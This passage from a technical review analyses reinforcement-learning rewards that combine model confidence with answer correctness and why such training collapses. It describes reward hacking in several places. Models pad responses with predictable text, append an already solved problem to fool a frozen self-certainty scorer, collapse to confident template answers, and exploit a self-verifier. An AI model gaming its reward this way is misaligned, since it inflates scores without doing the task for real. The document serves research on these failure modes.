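Adding a correctness reward removes the worst incentive of a confidence reward, because a confident wrong answer no longer earns a high score. Papers on several mixed designs report accuracy gains over a correctness reward alone, from under one point to about six, mostly for models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics. But the confidence term can still determine the direction of training by itself when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong.

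The simplest mixture pushes confidence in one direction whether or not the answer is right. *Know When to Explore* (2025) studies this with a toy policy that draws an action *a* from a distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(a)+\alpha\ln\sigma\right]$$

Suppose a policy draws its action a from a bell curve and the reward is −(a − 5)², so the best action is 5. With an entropy weight α of 0.5, the optimal standard deviation σ is 0.5, so the policy keeps missing by about half a unit even after the curve is centered on 5. With a negative α, the objective grows without limit as σ approaches zero, so the policy can settle on a wrong action before it has tried a better one. Most language model rewards that combine confidence with correctness avoid this by making the effect of confidence depend on whether the answer is correct.

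### Lucky guess or useful discovery?

Designers tend to agree that a confident wrong answer deserves the largest penalty, but they disagree about a hesitant right answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CONFCLIP*, treat it as a probable lucky guess that should earn less. They multiply a correctness reward of +1 or −1 by *s*, the exponential of the response's average log-probability. Xie, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Exploration in RLVR*, treat the same answer as a promising new path that should earn more. Their method, UCAS, leaves the reward alone and multiplies the advantage by

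$$W=\begin{cases}e^{-\alpha\hat C} & \text{if the answer is right}\\ e^{\alpha\hat C} & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

where Ĉ is the response's confidence relative to its group, measured in standard deviations. The table applies both rules to the four rollouts from the GRPO example, with α at 0.2 and with Ĉ computed from the average log-probabilities for simplicity.

| Rollout | Correctness alone | ConfClip, before clipping | UCAS, response level |
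|---|---|---|---|
| A: most confident, wrong | −1.00 | −1.19 | −1.31 |
| B: fairly confident, right | +1.00 | +1.16 | +0.91 |
| C: fairly hesitant, wrong | −1.00 | −0.77 | −0.91 |
| D: most hesitant, right | +1.00 | +0.81 | +1.31 |

Both methods correct the fault of the plain sum, which penalised the confident mistake less than the hesitant one.

ConfClip and UCAS behave very differently if all four answers are wrong. ConfClip's advantages become −1.43, −0.35, +0.53 and +1.25, because GRPO normalises the rewards after confidence has changed them. Training then makes D more likely even though it is wrong, and reinforces it more strongly than either of the right answers in the table. UCAS does nothing, because it multiplies advantages that are already zero. When all the answers are right, ConfClip likewise trains on confidence alone and UCAS does not train at all.

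### Bonuses for confident right answers

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *From Meta-Thought to Execution*, add a separate confidence term to the correctness reward. They look at the entropy wherever the model writes a number that does not appear in the question, since such numbers usually come from a calculation. The largest of these entropies, H_max, gives a confidence score c = e^(−H_max), and the added term is

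$$r_{\text{confidence}}=\begin{cases}\alpha c & \text{if the answer is right}\\ -\beta c & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

They describe this as calibration, but it is a weighted version of the earlier reward of c or −c, which is not a proper scoring rule. If the answer is right with probability q and the model can vary c freely, the expected value of the term is

$$c\left[q\alpha-(1-q)\beta\right]$$

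This is linear in c, so the model does best by being completely certain when q is above β/(α + β) and as uncertain as possible when q is below it. If β is three times α, the threshold is 0.75, and the model does best with full confidence in an answer that is right 80% of the time and almost none in one that is right 70% of the time. Changing the weights only moves the threshold. ConfClip before clipping has the same all-or-nothing incentive, with a threshold of one half.

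A real model can't set c freely, because the score depends on the text it has written, so training may stop well short of the extremes. Wang and Zhang's results suggest that their method makes the scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In Llama 3.1 8B trained by a standard method, 24.4% of wrong answers and 20.1% of right ones had a score above 0.5. With their method, 15.3% of wrong answers and 32.1% of right ones did. However, their method also changed the supervised training that came first, so the confidence reward may not explain all of the improvement. The scores are still far from probabilities of being right. The model answered 86.7% of GSM8K questions correctly, yet most of its right answers scored below 0.5.

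Using the maximum entropy removes the incentive to pad, because adding predictable text can't lower a maximum. Wang and Zhang compared the maximum, average and minimum entropy on four models and six sets of arithmetic problems, always starting from the same kind of supervised model. Using the maximum raised average accuracy by 0.9 to 2.2 points over rewarding correctness alone. Using the average or minimum gave slightly lower accuracy than correctness alone on three of the four models. The largest gain, for Qwen2.5-7B, came mostly from one benchmark of questions about tables, where accuracy rose from 64.5% to 73.9%. The model's average gain on the other five benchmarks was about 0.7 points.

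The model's remaining incentive is to avoid writing numbers it is uncertain about. It could skip a difficult intermediate result or describe the step in words, which would remove that step from the score. Counting the calculated numbers in each response before and after training would show whether this happens.

### Why ConfClip needs its clip

Without a limit on *s*, ConfClip can collapse into low-confidence wrong answers. Suppose a group of seven has one right answer with *s* at 0.3, three wrong answers at 0.9 and three at 0.1. The average reward is −0.39. The right answer scores 0.69 above that average. The three low-confidence wrong answers each score 0.29 above it, or 0.86 in total, so training pushes harder towards them than towards the right answer.

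Zhang, Chen and colleagues saw this failure when they added the unclipped reward to GSPO, a newer algorithm related to GRPO. Within a few steps the model produced only wrong answers, and the probabilities it gave its responses ended several orders of magnitude lower than with clipping. To prevent this, they clip *s* to between 0.8 and 1, so right answers receive rewards of 0.8 to 1 and wrong ones −0.8 to −1. In the example, every wrong answer then falls below the average reward.

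This protection depends on group size. With these limits, a wrong answer can't get a positive advantage in a group of fewer than ten that contains at least one right answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues sampled seven rollouts for their 3-billion-parameter model but 14 for the 7-billion one. In a group of 14, a wrong answer can get a positive advantage if nearly all the wrong answers are very confident. The clip also doesn't guarantee this protection in groups with no right answer. If six wrong answers each get a reward of −0.8 and a seventh gets −0.85, GRPO scales that small gap up to a full-sized update.

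The clip also removes the effect of confidence on the reward for much of training. An *s* of 0.8 corresponds to an average log-probability of −0.22, and the Qwen base model in the weight-blending experiment started with an entropy of at least 0.49 nats. A model like that would start with most responses at the floor, where the reward is just rescaled correctness. This fits the observed response lengths, which matched those of ordinary GRPO early in training and were shorter later.

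The accuracy gains are modest. After one pass through the MATH training problems, Qwen2.5-3B with ConfClip scored 64.3% on MATH, against 63.1% with GRPO, and 79.2% on GSM8K, against 78.4%. On the 2024 AIME, its average success rate over 32 attempts rose from 1.8% to 5.2%. For Qwen2.5-7B trained with GSPO, adding ConfClip raised that average from 4.3% to 5.4%, but the model solved only five of the 30 problems at least once, down from seven. A drop of two problems is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the loss of variety that a bonus for confident right answers would tend to cause.

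### Penalising errors that training has reinforced

ACE, the method of Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, leaves right answers alone and changes only the penalty for wrong ones:

$$A_{\text{ACE}}=\hat A\left[1+\alpha\log\left(1+e^{c}\right)\right]\qquad c=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here c measures how much more probable the response has become since the start of training. A wrong answer that has become more probable gets a larger penalty. With α at 1, the penalty is multiplied by 3.13 when c is 2, by 1.69 when c is 0 and by 1.05 when c is −3.

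Because c measures a change, ACE can miss errors that the starting model already made confidently. If a wrong response has the same high probability as before training, its c is 0, whereas one whose probability has risen from one in a million to one in a thousand has a c of 6.9, although it is still rare. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly calibrated reference model would make the score unreliable.

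In practice they divide c by the response's length, which weakens the distinction considerably. If training has raised one wrong response's average log-probability per token by 0.2 and lowered another's by 0.2, the multipliers are 1.80 and 1.60 respectively. The main effect is then to make the penalty for every wrong answer about 1.7 times its usual size, whatever the answer's confidence.

An ablation provides some evidence that this uniform part matters. Xu and colleagues replaced log(1 + e^c) with the larger of c and 0, which gives no extra penalty unless the response has become more probable. Pass@32 on MATH500 was 91.3% with GRPO, 93.1% with this version and 94.3% with the original. They attribute the gain from 93.1% to 94.3% to the smoother formula, but the original also penalises all wrong answers more than this version does. A run that multiplied every wrong answer's advantage by 1.69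 would separate the two explanations.

Their main results compare pass@32 on MATH500, averaged over five training runs for each trained model.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 93.5% | 91.3% | 94.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 90.6% | 88.6% | 91.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 84.8% | 79.3% | 81.5% |

Training with ACE preserved solutions that GRPO lost and raised pass@1 by 0.7 to 1.2 points over GRPO. Xu and colleagues claim that ACE expands what the model can solve, but the Qwen models gained less than a point over their untrained versions, and Llama remained 3.3 points below its own. On the 2025 AIME, which has only 30 problems, ACE raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pass@32 from 33.7% to 36.4%.

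ACE is a detached method, and Xu and colleagues derive what detaching leaves out. Differentiating the corresponding penalty in full would push down a response's probability in proportion to log(1 + e^c) plus the derivative of that expression. ACE applies only the log(1 + e^c) term, which is 58% of the full push when c is 0 and 71% when c is 2.

### Penalising certainty to preserve exploration

UCAS comes closest of the methods here to using raw logits, but it does not use the maximum logit. Its response-level score is logsumexp(z) minus the mean logit, averaged over the response. This equals self-certainty plus the constant log V, so adding the same constant to every logit does not change it.

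A second stage uses the raw logit of each token the model wrote. Xie, Pan and colleagues rescale these logits so that the lowest in each response becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then subtract β times the rescaled logit from each token's advantage. For right answers, the advantage can't fall below zero. Both stages adjust the advantage and leave the reward unchanged.

Rescaling leaves an offset that varies between steps, but the offset does less harm here than in a maximum-logit reward for the whole response. It is the same whichever token the model samples, so its effects on different tokens cancel on average and it mainly adds noise. The rest of the penalty applies to the sampled token's log-probability and, by the earlier result, acts on average as an entropy bonus. If the lowest and highest logits are held fixed, the bonus has a weight of β/R, where R is the gap between them. With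 β at 0.01, the value Xie, Pan and colleagues found best, and an assumed gap of 20, the weight is 0.0005. They call the penalty asymmetric because of the limit at zero, but that limit should rarely matter, since right answers usually have advantages far larger than 0.01.

They compared UCAS with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. These are average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks.

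| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 41.2% | 50.5% |
| DAPO with response-level weights | 44.7% | 54.6% |
| DAPO with token-level penalty | 45.1% | 52.7% |
| DAPO with both (UCAS) | 47.3% | 56.7% |

Entropy fell early in the UCAS runs but later recovered, and responses became longer. Confidence-only training usually has the opposite effects. Still, a gain of 3.9 points from changing advantages by at most 0.01 is surprisingly large. Comparing the penalty with a plain entropy bonus of the same strength would show whether the raw logits add anything.

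The model still has an incentive to be hesitant, even where certainty is appropriate. Correct answers get more weight when the model was unsure of them, so routine steps can be reinforced less. On MATH500, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered accuracy from 80.4% to 78.4%, and raising the response-level strength from 0.2 to 0.4 lowered it to 78.8%. Xie, Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger settings flatten the distribution at steps that need certainty and let confidence outweigh correctness.

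### Rewarding falls in entropy

A model that is solving a hard problem may need to be uncertain before it can settle on an approach. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERR+*, therefore reward drops in entropy instead of low entropy. For a reasoning trace of T tokens, they compute

$$\mathrm{ERR}=\frac{\sum_{t=2}^{T}\max\left(H_{t-1}-H_t-0.01,\;0\right)}{\log(T+1)}$$

A right answer earns 1 + 0.3 × ERR, up to 1.5. A wrong answer earns only 0.1 for its format, so lowering entropy before a wrong answer adds no reward. A second phase of training replaces the ERR bonus with a bonus for right answers that are shorter than others in their group.

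The method is based on the observation that correct traces have more and larger entropy drops than incorrect ones. After training on GSM8K with this method, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averaged 68.4% on five benchmarks with responses of 5,450 tokens, compared with 64.2% and 7,240 tokens for GRPO. However, 68.4% was the best of four runs. Their average was 66.1%, which roughly halves the gain over GRPO. The method's first phase alone reached 66.8%.

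Rewarding changes in entropy did better than penalising its level. PEAR, which penalises average entropy during reasoning, shortened Qwen3-4B's responses but lowered its accuracy on the 2024 AIME to 33.3%. GRPO scored 53.3%, and ERR+, which rewards changes in entropy, scored 60.0%.

Even when only correct answers earn the bonus, a badly chosen length adjustment can evidently teach a model to reason too briefly for harder problems. When Jiang and colleagues divided the total drop by T instead of log(T + 1), responses shrank to 2,063 tokens and accuracy fell to 48.6%. Dividing by the square root of T gave responses of 3,314 tokens and 53.3% accuracy.

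Dividing by the logarithm creates the opposite incentive. If a trace grows from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens and its entropy drops at the same rate per token, its ERR rises by about 83%. A model could exploit this by repeatedly becoming uncertain and then certain again. Jiang and colleagues looked for such cycles and found that the total rise in entropy stayed about equal to the total drop. But the two totals must nearly match in any long trace, because they differ only by the gap between the first and last entropy. Entropy also changed direction less often in each response, 610 times compared with 1,013 under GRPO, but the responses were shorter and the rate per token was nearly the same, at 0.46 compared with 0.44.

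The cap may limit this incentive. A right answer with a 1,600-token trace earns the maximum reward once its drops total 12.3 nats. If the trace has hundreds of separate drops, they need to average only a few hundredths of a nat each. If most right answers reach the cap, those answers all earn the same reward, and the first phase is close to ordinary training on correctness. Measuring the share of right answers that reach the cap would show whether this happens.

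The total drop is also weak evidence of when the model committed to its answer. A model may decide early and spend the remaining tokens justifying its choice. A reward could discourage this rationalisation by favouring confidence in the final answer that builds gradually and penalising early commitment. However, it would also reward delay on easy questions, where early certainty is justified.

### Confidence in the reference answer

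Correctness and confidence can also merge into a single quantity, the probability that the model gives to the reference answer after its own reasoning. Being sure of a wrong answer then lowers the reward, because it leaves less probability for the right one. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared two versions, where z is the reasoning and a* the reference answer:

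$$R_{\text{prob}}=\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)\qquad R_{\text{log}}=\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)$$

The first reward equals the probability that the model would write exactly a* after that reasoning, so its expected value is the same as that of a correctness reward for an exact match. The second reward is the logarithmic score. Both need a reference answer, but neither needs a program to check the model's answer. Training differentiates the log-probability reward, so it reinforces reasoning that makes a* more likely and also trains the model directly to write a*, as in supervised fine-tuning.

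With short answers, both worked about as well as a correctness reward when the model always chose its most likely token. The table gives results on MATH for two instruction-tuned models with 3 billion parameters each. Perplexity is the exponential of the reference answer's negative average log-probability, so lower is better.

| Model and measurement | Correctness | Probability | Log-probability |
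|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, most likely tokens | 55.9% | 56.5% | 56.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, sampled at temperature 1 | 55.4% | 53.3% | 44.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, perplexity | 8.25 | 5.85 | 1.55 |
| Llama 3.2, most likely tokens | 42.7% | 44.2% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.2, sampled at temperature 1 | 41.4% | 41.4% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.2, perplexity | 13.87 | 7.14 | 2.21 |

The log-probability reward lowered accuracy only when the models sampled their answers. The 70% and 30% example showed the same trade-off between sampled accuracy and calibration. Reducing the probability of a right answer from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the log-probability reward by 4.6 but barely changes the other reward. Training on log-probability therefore keeps some probability on every plausible answer, so sampling sometimes picks a wrong one.

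For long answers, the log-probability reward still increases noticeably with better reasoning, but the probability reward is too small to produce a useful update. Suppose a reference proof has 500 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.1. Its total log-probability is −550, so its probability is about 10^(−239). Better reasoning that raises the average by 0.01 adds 5 to the log-probability reward. It also multiplies the probability by 148, but the result is still only about 10^(−237). Kwiatkowski and colleagues did not divide rewards by their standard deviation, which would have magnified these differences.

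On a set of mathematical proofs, the probability reward barely changed Llama's average log-probability per token, which went from −1.287 before training to −1.286. The log-probability reward raised it to −1.112, close to the −1.113 reached by supervised fine-tuning with no reasoning. Training with the log-probability reward had become much like that fine-tuning, because Llama's reasoning had shrunk from 474 tokens to 9, and Qwen's from 226 to 5.

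Using the reference answer stops the model from rewarding its own mistakes, but the reward still favours whatever makes the reference text easiest to predict. Before training, shorter reasoning tended to come with a higher log-probability for the reference answer, so training favoured shorter reasoning. On short mathematics answers, the reasoning shrank at first and then recovered, presumably because the model needs it to find the answer, but on proofs it never recovered. A stronger KL penalty or a penalty on short reasoning kept the reasoning longer, but the models then predicted the reference proofs less well.

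## What delays or prevents the damage?

Most of the remedies researchers have tried only delay collapse, because a model can still raise its reward by growing more confident in wrong answers. Training on a few dozen problems has avoided collapse in the runs so far, and combining self-certainty with answer voting has postponed it by at least a few hundred steps. A check that doesn't depend on the model, such as running a program against tests, removes this incentive, but a model can still exploit whatever the check doesn't measure.

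### Training settings and early stopping

He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the number of rollouts, the KL penalty and the mini-batch size, which is the number of problems behind each weight update. Under majority voting, more rollouts made training collapse sooner. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts and within 220 with 16, but lasted a full pass through the data with eight or fewer. A vote over more rollouts identifies the model's most probable answer more reliably, so the updates push more consistently in one direction. A KL penalty of 0.005 delayed collapse by about 40 steps. A long run that combined the most stabilising settings still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

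Mini-batch size had the largest effect. With one problem per mini-batch, training collapsed within 20 steps. He and colleagues attribute this to stale rewards, since the later updates in a step use rollouts from a policy that has already changed. But each step covered 64 problems, so 20 steps made up to 1,280 updates. The long run made about 1,000 updates if it used one per step, the setting their tuning favoured. In that case, the two runs lasted for a similar number of updates, and staleness may matter less than it seems.

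The evidence on temperature is mixed. He et al. found that raising it to 1.2 delayed collapse for token entropy, average log-probability and sequence probability, but self-certainty did better at 1.0. Jin et al. also recommend high temperatures, but in their own code runs, all four rewards ended with higher accuracy at 0.8 (12.8% to 13.4%) than at 1.2 (11.0% to 12.1%), although the runs may not have ended at the same step.

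Stopping training early is simpler. In Jin and colleagues' default runs, accuracy peaked between steps 30 and 50, depending on the reward. However, finding the peak requires many labelled questions. With 500 questions and accuracy near 60%, the standard error is 2.2 points, so a decline of a point or two would be hard to detect. A sudden change in response length is a warning sign that is easier to monitor because it needs no labels.

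### Using collapse as a test

He et al. use the time a model takes to collapse to predict how much it will gain from ordinary training with correctness rewards. They train the model with majority voting until fewer than 1% of its rewards match those an answer key would give, and call that point the model collapse step. Using mini-batches of one problem to speed up the process, they found collapse steps of 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 for seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. Models that collapsed later gained more on the 2024 AIME from training with correctness rewards, and He et al. report that the collapse step predicted these gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 did.

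The sample is small. Of the seven models, three collapsed almost at once and four lasted over 100 steps, so a measure that only separated strong model families from weak ones might do nearly as well.

The test also needs reference answers, although He and colleagues state that it doesn't. The training runs without them, but the measurement requires them because the paper's definition compares each reward with the true one. A label-free version would need another sign of collapse, such as the same answer appearing for unrelated questions. He and colleagues estimate that the test uses 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training runs on all seven models, assuming 32 problems per step. With their default of 64, the saving would be 2.8 times.

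The runs also complicate Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that confidence rewards work when a model starts with high entropy. In both the Qwen and Llama families, base models started with higher entropy than fine-tuned models but collapsed sooner. Qwen2.5-1.5B had almost no correct rewards by step 200, while the distilled reasoning model built on a Qwen model of the same size stayed above 80% throughout. High entropy may leave more room for early gains without helping a model avoid collapse in longer training.

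### Confidence first, tests later

Starting with a short period of confidence training might reduce the number of tests that have to be run, if correctness training still works afterwards. Jin and colleagues tried this by training confidence-trained models for another 40 steps with GRPO, using software tests. The table gives the LiveCodeBench accuracy they report for the resulting models.

| Confidence reward used first | Switch at step 50 | Switch at step 105 |
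|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.1% | 12.0% |
| Token entropy | 15.1% | 14.8% |
| Average log-probability | 14.3% | 13.9% |
| Top-two gap | 14.6% | 14.2% |

Training with tests from the start reached 15.4%. Jin and colleagues conclude that late switches do damage that GRPO cannot repair, because the collapsed model no longer produces varied rollouts to learn from. The results support this clearly only for self-certainty, where a switch at step 80 also reached just 12.5%. After token entropy, the late switch lowered the result by 0.3 points, and accuracy was still rising when the run ended. The two models had almost the same entropy at step 105 (0.14 and 0.13, measured as the average −log p of their sampled tokens), so low entropy alone can't explain why only one recovered. The model trained on average log-probability had the lowest entropy, about 0.08, and its accuracy fell to 12.9% after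 a brief peak of 13.9%.

Switching early seems to reduce the amount of training needed with tests, since 40 steps came close to the result of 100. But if GRPO from the original model is also near 15% after 40 steps, the 50 steps of confidence training contributed nothing.

### Training on fewer problems

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority voting on random subsets of between 32 and 16,384 problems. Each run lasted 600 steps, with 32 problems per step. Training stayed stable on the subsets of 32 and 128 problems but collapsed on those of 512 or more. The results for 32 and 512 problems held in repeats with all three random seeds.

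Holding the number of steps fixed makes this a good test. The model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest subset and only about once in the largest, so repeating the same problems evidently does not cause collapse. In another comparison, training collapsed within one pass on datasets of 40,000 and 56,000 problems but not on smaller ones. This result is harder to interpret because one pass through a larger dataset also takes more steps.

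They suggest that a model can fit a few problems with small, local changes to its weights, whereas fitting many requires changes that affect everything. The KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 after training on 32 problems and about twice that after training on 512. This supports the explanation only weakly, because they measured the divergence on the training problems.

Small training sets suit test-time training, in which a model adapts to the questions it has to answer. Training on the 40 problems of the 2023 AMC improved accuracy on those problems and on the 2024 AIME, without a collapse. A harsher test used 32 problems for which the model's most common answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 steps, the most common answer was wrong on every problem, but accuracy on both competitions still improved. The model can't have gained from learning those wrong answers, so the improvement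 more likely came from better formatting or more concise solutions.

The model kept its general ability but became consistently wrong on the 32 problems it had trained on. That makes the result less reassuring for test-time training, where the training problems are the ones the user wants answered.

Confidence rewards seem less safe than voting on small training sets. Jin and colleagues trained on the 279 problems of LiveCodeBench with each of their four rewards. Responses shortened sharply around step 70, later than in the main runs. Accuracy on those problems fell from 16% to 10% with self-certainty but stayed near 14% with token entropy. These results don't contradict the voting study, in which training was safe on 128 problems but not on 512, because 279 lies between the two.

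### Why more problems can make collapse likelier

If each problem merely sharpened towards its own most common answer, the number of problems shouldn't matter. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the effect with a model in which the problems share parameters. Each problem has two possible answers, + and −, and a score z that gives + a probability of p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The score for problem *i* has two parts:

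$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v$$

Only problem *i* uses u_i, while every problem uses v, and λ sets how strongly v affects them. In a language model, v might stand for a preferred format or a favourite number. With three samples per problem and a reward for agreeing with the majority, the average push on a score is

$$F(z)=p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

This is zero when p is one half and otherwise points towards the answer the model already prefers. With N problems and step size η, the scores change at the rate

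$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

where ⟨F⟩ is the average push over all the problems. The term in F(z_i) is a problem's own sharpening, which slows as N grows because each problem appears in fewer batches. The term in ⟨F⟩ comes from the shared parameter. It doesn't slow, because every problem contributes to it.

If half the problems favour + and half favour −, their pushes on v cancel. Suppose sampling noise then moves v slightly towards +. This moves p a little further from 0.5 on problems favouring + and a little closer to 0.5 on those favouring −. When p is between 0.21 and 0.79, a problem's push grows as p moves away from 0.5, so the average push turns positive and v moves further towards +. Outside that range, the push shrinks as p moves away from 0.5, and the disturbance dies away.

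Collapse is therefore a race. If the problems settle on their own answers quickly, they leave the unstable range before v has moved far. With more problems, each takes longer to settle and v has more time to grow. By the time the problems leave the range, the disturbance has grown by a factor of e^Λ, where

$$\Lambda=\lambda^2 N\ln\frac{F^*}{F(a)}$$

Here a is the initial size of the scores and F* ≈ 0.096 is the largest value F can take. Simulated runs tended to collapse once Λ passed about 2.6. With λ at 0.1 and an initial probability of 0.62 for each preferred answer, this gives a threshold of roughly 510 problems, compared with 536 in the simulations. Above the threshold, all the problems converged on one answer and accuracy fell from 80% to 50%. When the initial probability was above 0.79, no run collapsed at any size tested.

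Ding then removed the shared direction from a real, though very small, network. A Transformer read six digits and decided whether the first three had a larger sum than the last three. If h(x) is its ordinary output score, the altered version used

$$z(x)=h(x)-h(\bar x)$$

where x̄ is the same input with its two halves swapped. Any change that adds the same amount to h for every input cancels out, so training can't push all the answers the same way by this route. The altered network never collapsed under majority voting. When Ding added an adjustable bias back to the output, collapse returned, and with a strong enough bias nearly every run collapsed.

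Restoring the bias makes the experiment convincing, because the subtraction also builds in a useful fact about the task, that swapping the halves reverses the answer. This fact alone might have prevented the collapse, but the network with the bias had the same advantage and still collapsed.

Predicting collapse from the starting network worked less well. The best method was right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. According to the theory, one network should have been stable, but 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. Ding also tried a bonus for keeping + and − balanced across problems. This stopped the network from giving the same answer to every problem, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network learned another rule that was balanced but unrelated to sums.

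Ding did not test pretrained language models, and the theory concerns votes rather than token-level confidence. Confidence rewards might be worse. In the voting model, the pushes on the shared parameter cancel until noise disturbs them, but a habit such as repeating predictable text could raise average confidence on every problem at once, so the pushes would add up from the start. Training on subsets of different sizes with token entropy as the reward would test this.

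### Two rewards instead of one

Joarder and colleagues combine answer voting with self-certainty because the two fail in different ways. Each rollout's voting reward is the share of rollouts that give the same answer, so if four of seven agree, each of the four gets 0.57. They normalise this reward and self-certainty separately within the group, then average the two advantages. Without separate normalisation, self-certainty dominates because its values are much larger, and they measured its effect on the gradient as about ten times that of voting.

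On its own, the combination delayed collapse but did not prevent it. Qwen2.5-1.5B kept its GSM8K accuracy between 65% and 73% up to step 200, but accuracy fell from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260, and the responses became short and template-like. Training with self-certainty alone fails in the same way. The combination probably collapsed because voting gives no advantage to any rollout once all of them agree, which leaves self-certainty as the only reward in those groups.

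To prevent this, they add a rule called KL-Cov, which looks for the tokens that do most to reduce entropy. For each token it multiplies two quantities, how far the token's log-probability is above the batch average and how far its advantage is. A large positive product usually marks a likely token that training is about to make likelier still. The 2% of tokens with the largest products get the loss

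$$-\rho A+\beta_{\text{cov}}\left|\log\rho\right|$$

where ρ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the model sampled it. The table shows how much of its best GSM8K accuracy each model kept at the end of training.

| Model | Steps | Correctness reward | Self-certainty | Two rewards with KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 340 | 97.7% | 0.0% | 88.9% |
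| Qwen2.5-3B | 340 | 98.0% | 0.0% | 95.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 240 | 99.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 200 | 99.0% | 80.9% | 97.8% |

Accuracy was also respectable in absolute terms. At step 160, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 80.7% on GSM8K, against 84.9% with correctness rewards.

It is less clear why KL-Cov works. Changing β_cov from 0.0005 to 0.1 made little difference, which Joarder and colleagues take as a sign of robustness. But a penalty of 0.0005 is close to no penalty. KL-Cov also removes the usual clipping from the selected tokens, and it did so in every run, so the benefit may come from that instead. Setting β_cov to zero while leaving those tokens unclipped would show whether the penalty matters.

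The method doesn't remove the cause of collapse, because a model that gave the same answer to every question with complete confidence would still earn the highest possible score from both rewards. The model did not collapse in this way during 200 to 340 steps of training, but each experiment used only one seed.

### Rewarding only the uncertain tokens

Selective Internal Feedback, the method of Lu and colleagues, bases the reward on only the least certain tokens in a response. Suppose a response has 90 easy tokens with a self-certainty of 25 and 10 hard ones with 15. If the reward averages all the tokens, raising self-certainty by 1 on every easy token adds 0.9 to it, while doing the same on every hard token adds only 0.1. If only the least certain tenth counts, the same increase on the hard tokens adds 1, and the easy tokens have no effect. With this reward, accuracy on held-out problems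 ended near 60% instead of falling to zero.

Padding could still inflate a reward of this form. If the model adds 100 more easy tokens, the least certain tenth grows to 20 tokens, half of them easy, and the reward rises from 15 to 20. The ordinary average would rise only from 24 to 24.5. Counting a fixed number of tokens instead of a fixed fraction would prevent this. Neither version would distinguish a hard step the model has learned to do correctly from one it has learned to do wrongly with confidence.

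### Should the scorer change with the model?

Self-certainty can be computed with the current policy, which changes during training, or with a frozen copy of the starting model. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* compared the two. With the frozen scorer, the policy learned after about 100 updates to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. The extra text was easy to predict, so it raised the average self-certainty. Responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed, while the run scored by the current policy remained stable.

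Freezing the scorer breaks the feedback loop between confidence and reward. If the starting model is both the scorer and the KL reference, the sharpening derived earlier for summed log-probability, which raises probabilities to the power 1 + 1/β, happens only once. The practical benefit is small, though, because with β at 0.04 the power is 26, which would make "7" about 200 billion times as likely as "8" in the "3 + 4" example.

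A frozen scorer also keeps its original faults. If it overrates solved examples or repeated sentences at the start, the policy can learn to exploit that at any point in the run. Yoon and colleagues' frozen likelihood bonus led to repetition in this way. Live scoring doesn't reliably protect against exploitation either, since self-certainty was scored live in the runs where Joarder and colleagues saw responses shrink to templates. The comparison in the Intuitor paper shows only that one exploit appeared sooner with a frozen scorer.

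### Choosing among samples without training

If repeated updates cause the damage, one option is to use confidence to select responses instead of training on it. The model generates several responses to each question, and a program keeps the one with the highest confidence score, as Kang and colleagues did with self-certainty. The weights never change, so the scores can't drift, and a bad choice on one question doesn't affect the next.

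There is also a limit on how far selection can go. Choosing the best of n responses moves the output distribution at most

$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

nats from the model's own, as measured by KL divergence. For 64 responses this is 3.2 nats, whereas training has no such limit unless a strong penalty imposes one.

Selecting the highest-scoring response can still favor bad responses if the score is faulty, and drawing more samples makes this worse. Suppose 1% of a model's responses are repetitive nonsense that gets the highest confidence. The chance of selecting a nonsense response is 4% with four samples but 47% with 64. This may partly explain why accuracy stopped improving or declined beyond 16 samples when Kang and colleagues selected responses by entropy or perplexity. Sampling fewer responses, or discarding any that never reach an answer, limits the harm. Selection also requires generating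 many responses to each question instead of one.

### Checking answers from outside

For many tasks, checking an answer is much easier than finding it. He and colleagues studied this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 5 and 7 can make 22 as 3 × 5 + 7, which takes search to find but only one line of arithmetic to check.

Researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles. After writing an expression, the model was prompted separately to judge whether the expression was valid and equal to the target, and its verdict became the reward. Both models reached higher accuracy on held-out puzzles with this reward than with average log-probability. Around step 200, the policy began to exploit the verifier and the verdicts became less accurate, but their accuracy then recovered while the true success rate kept rising.

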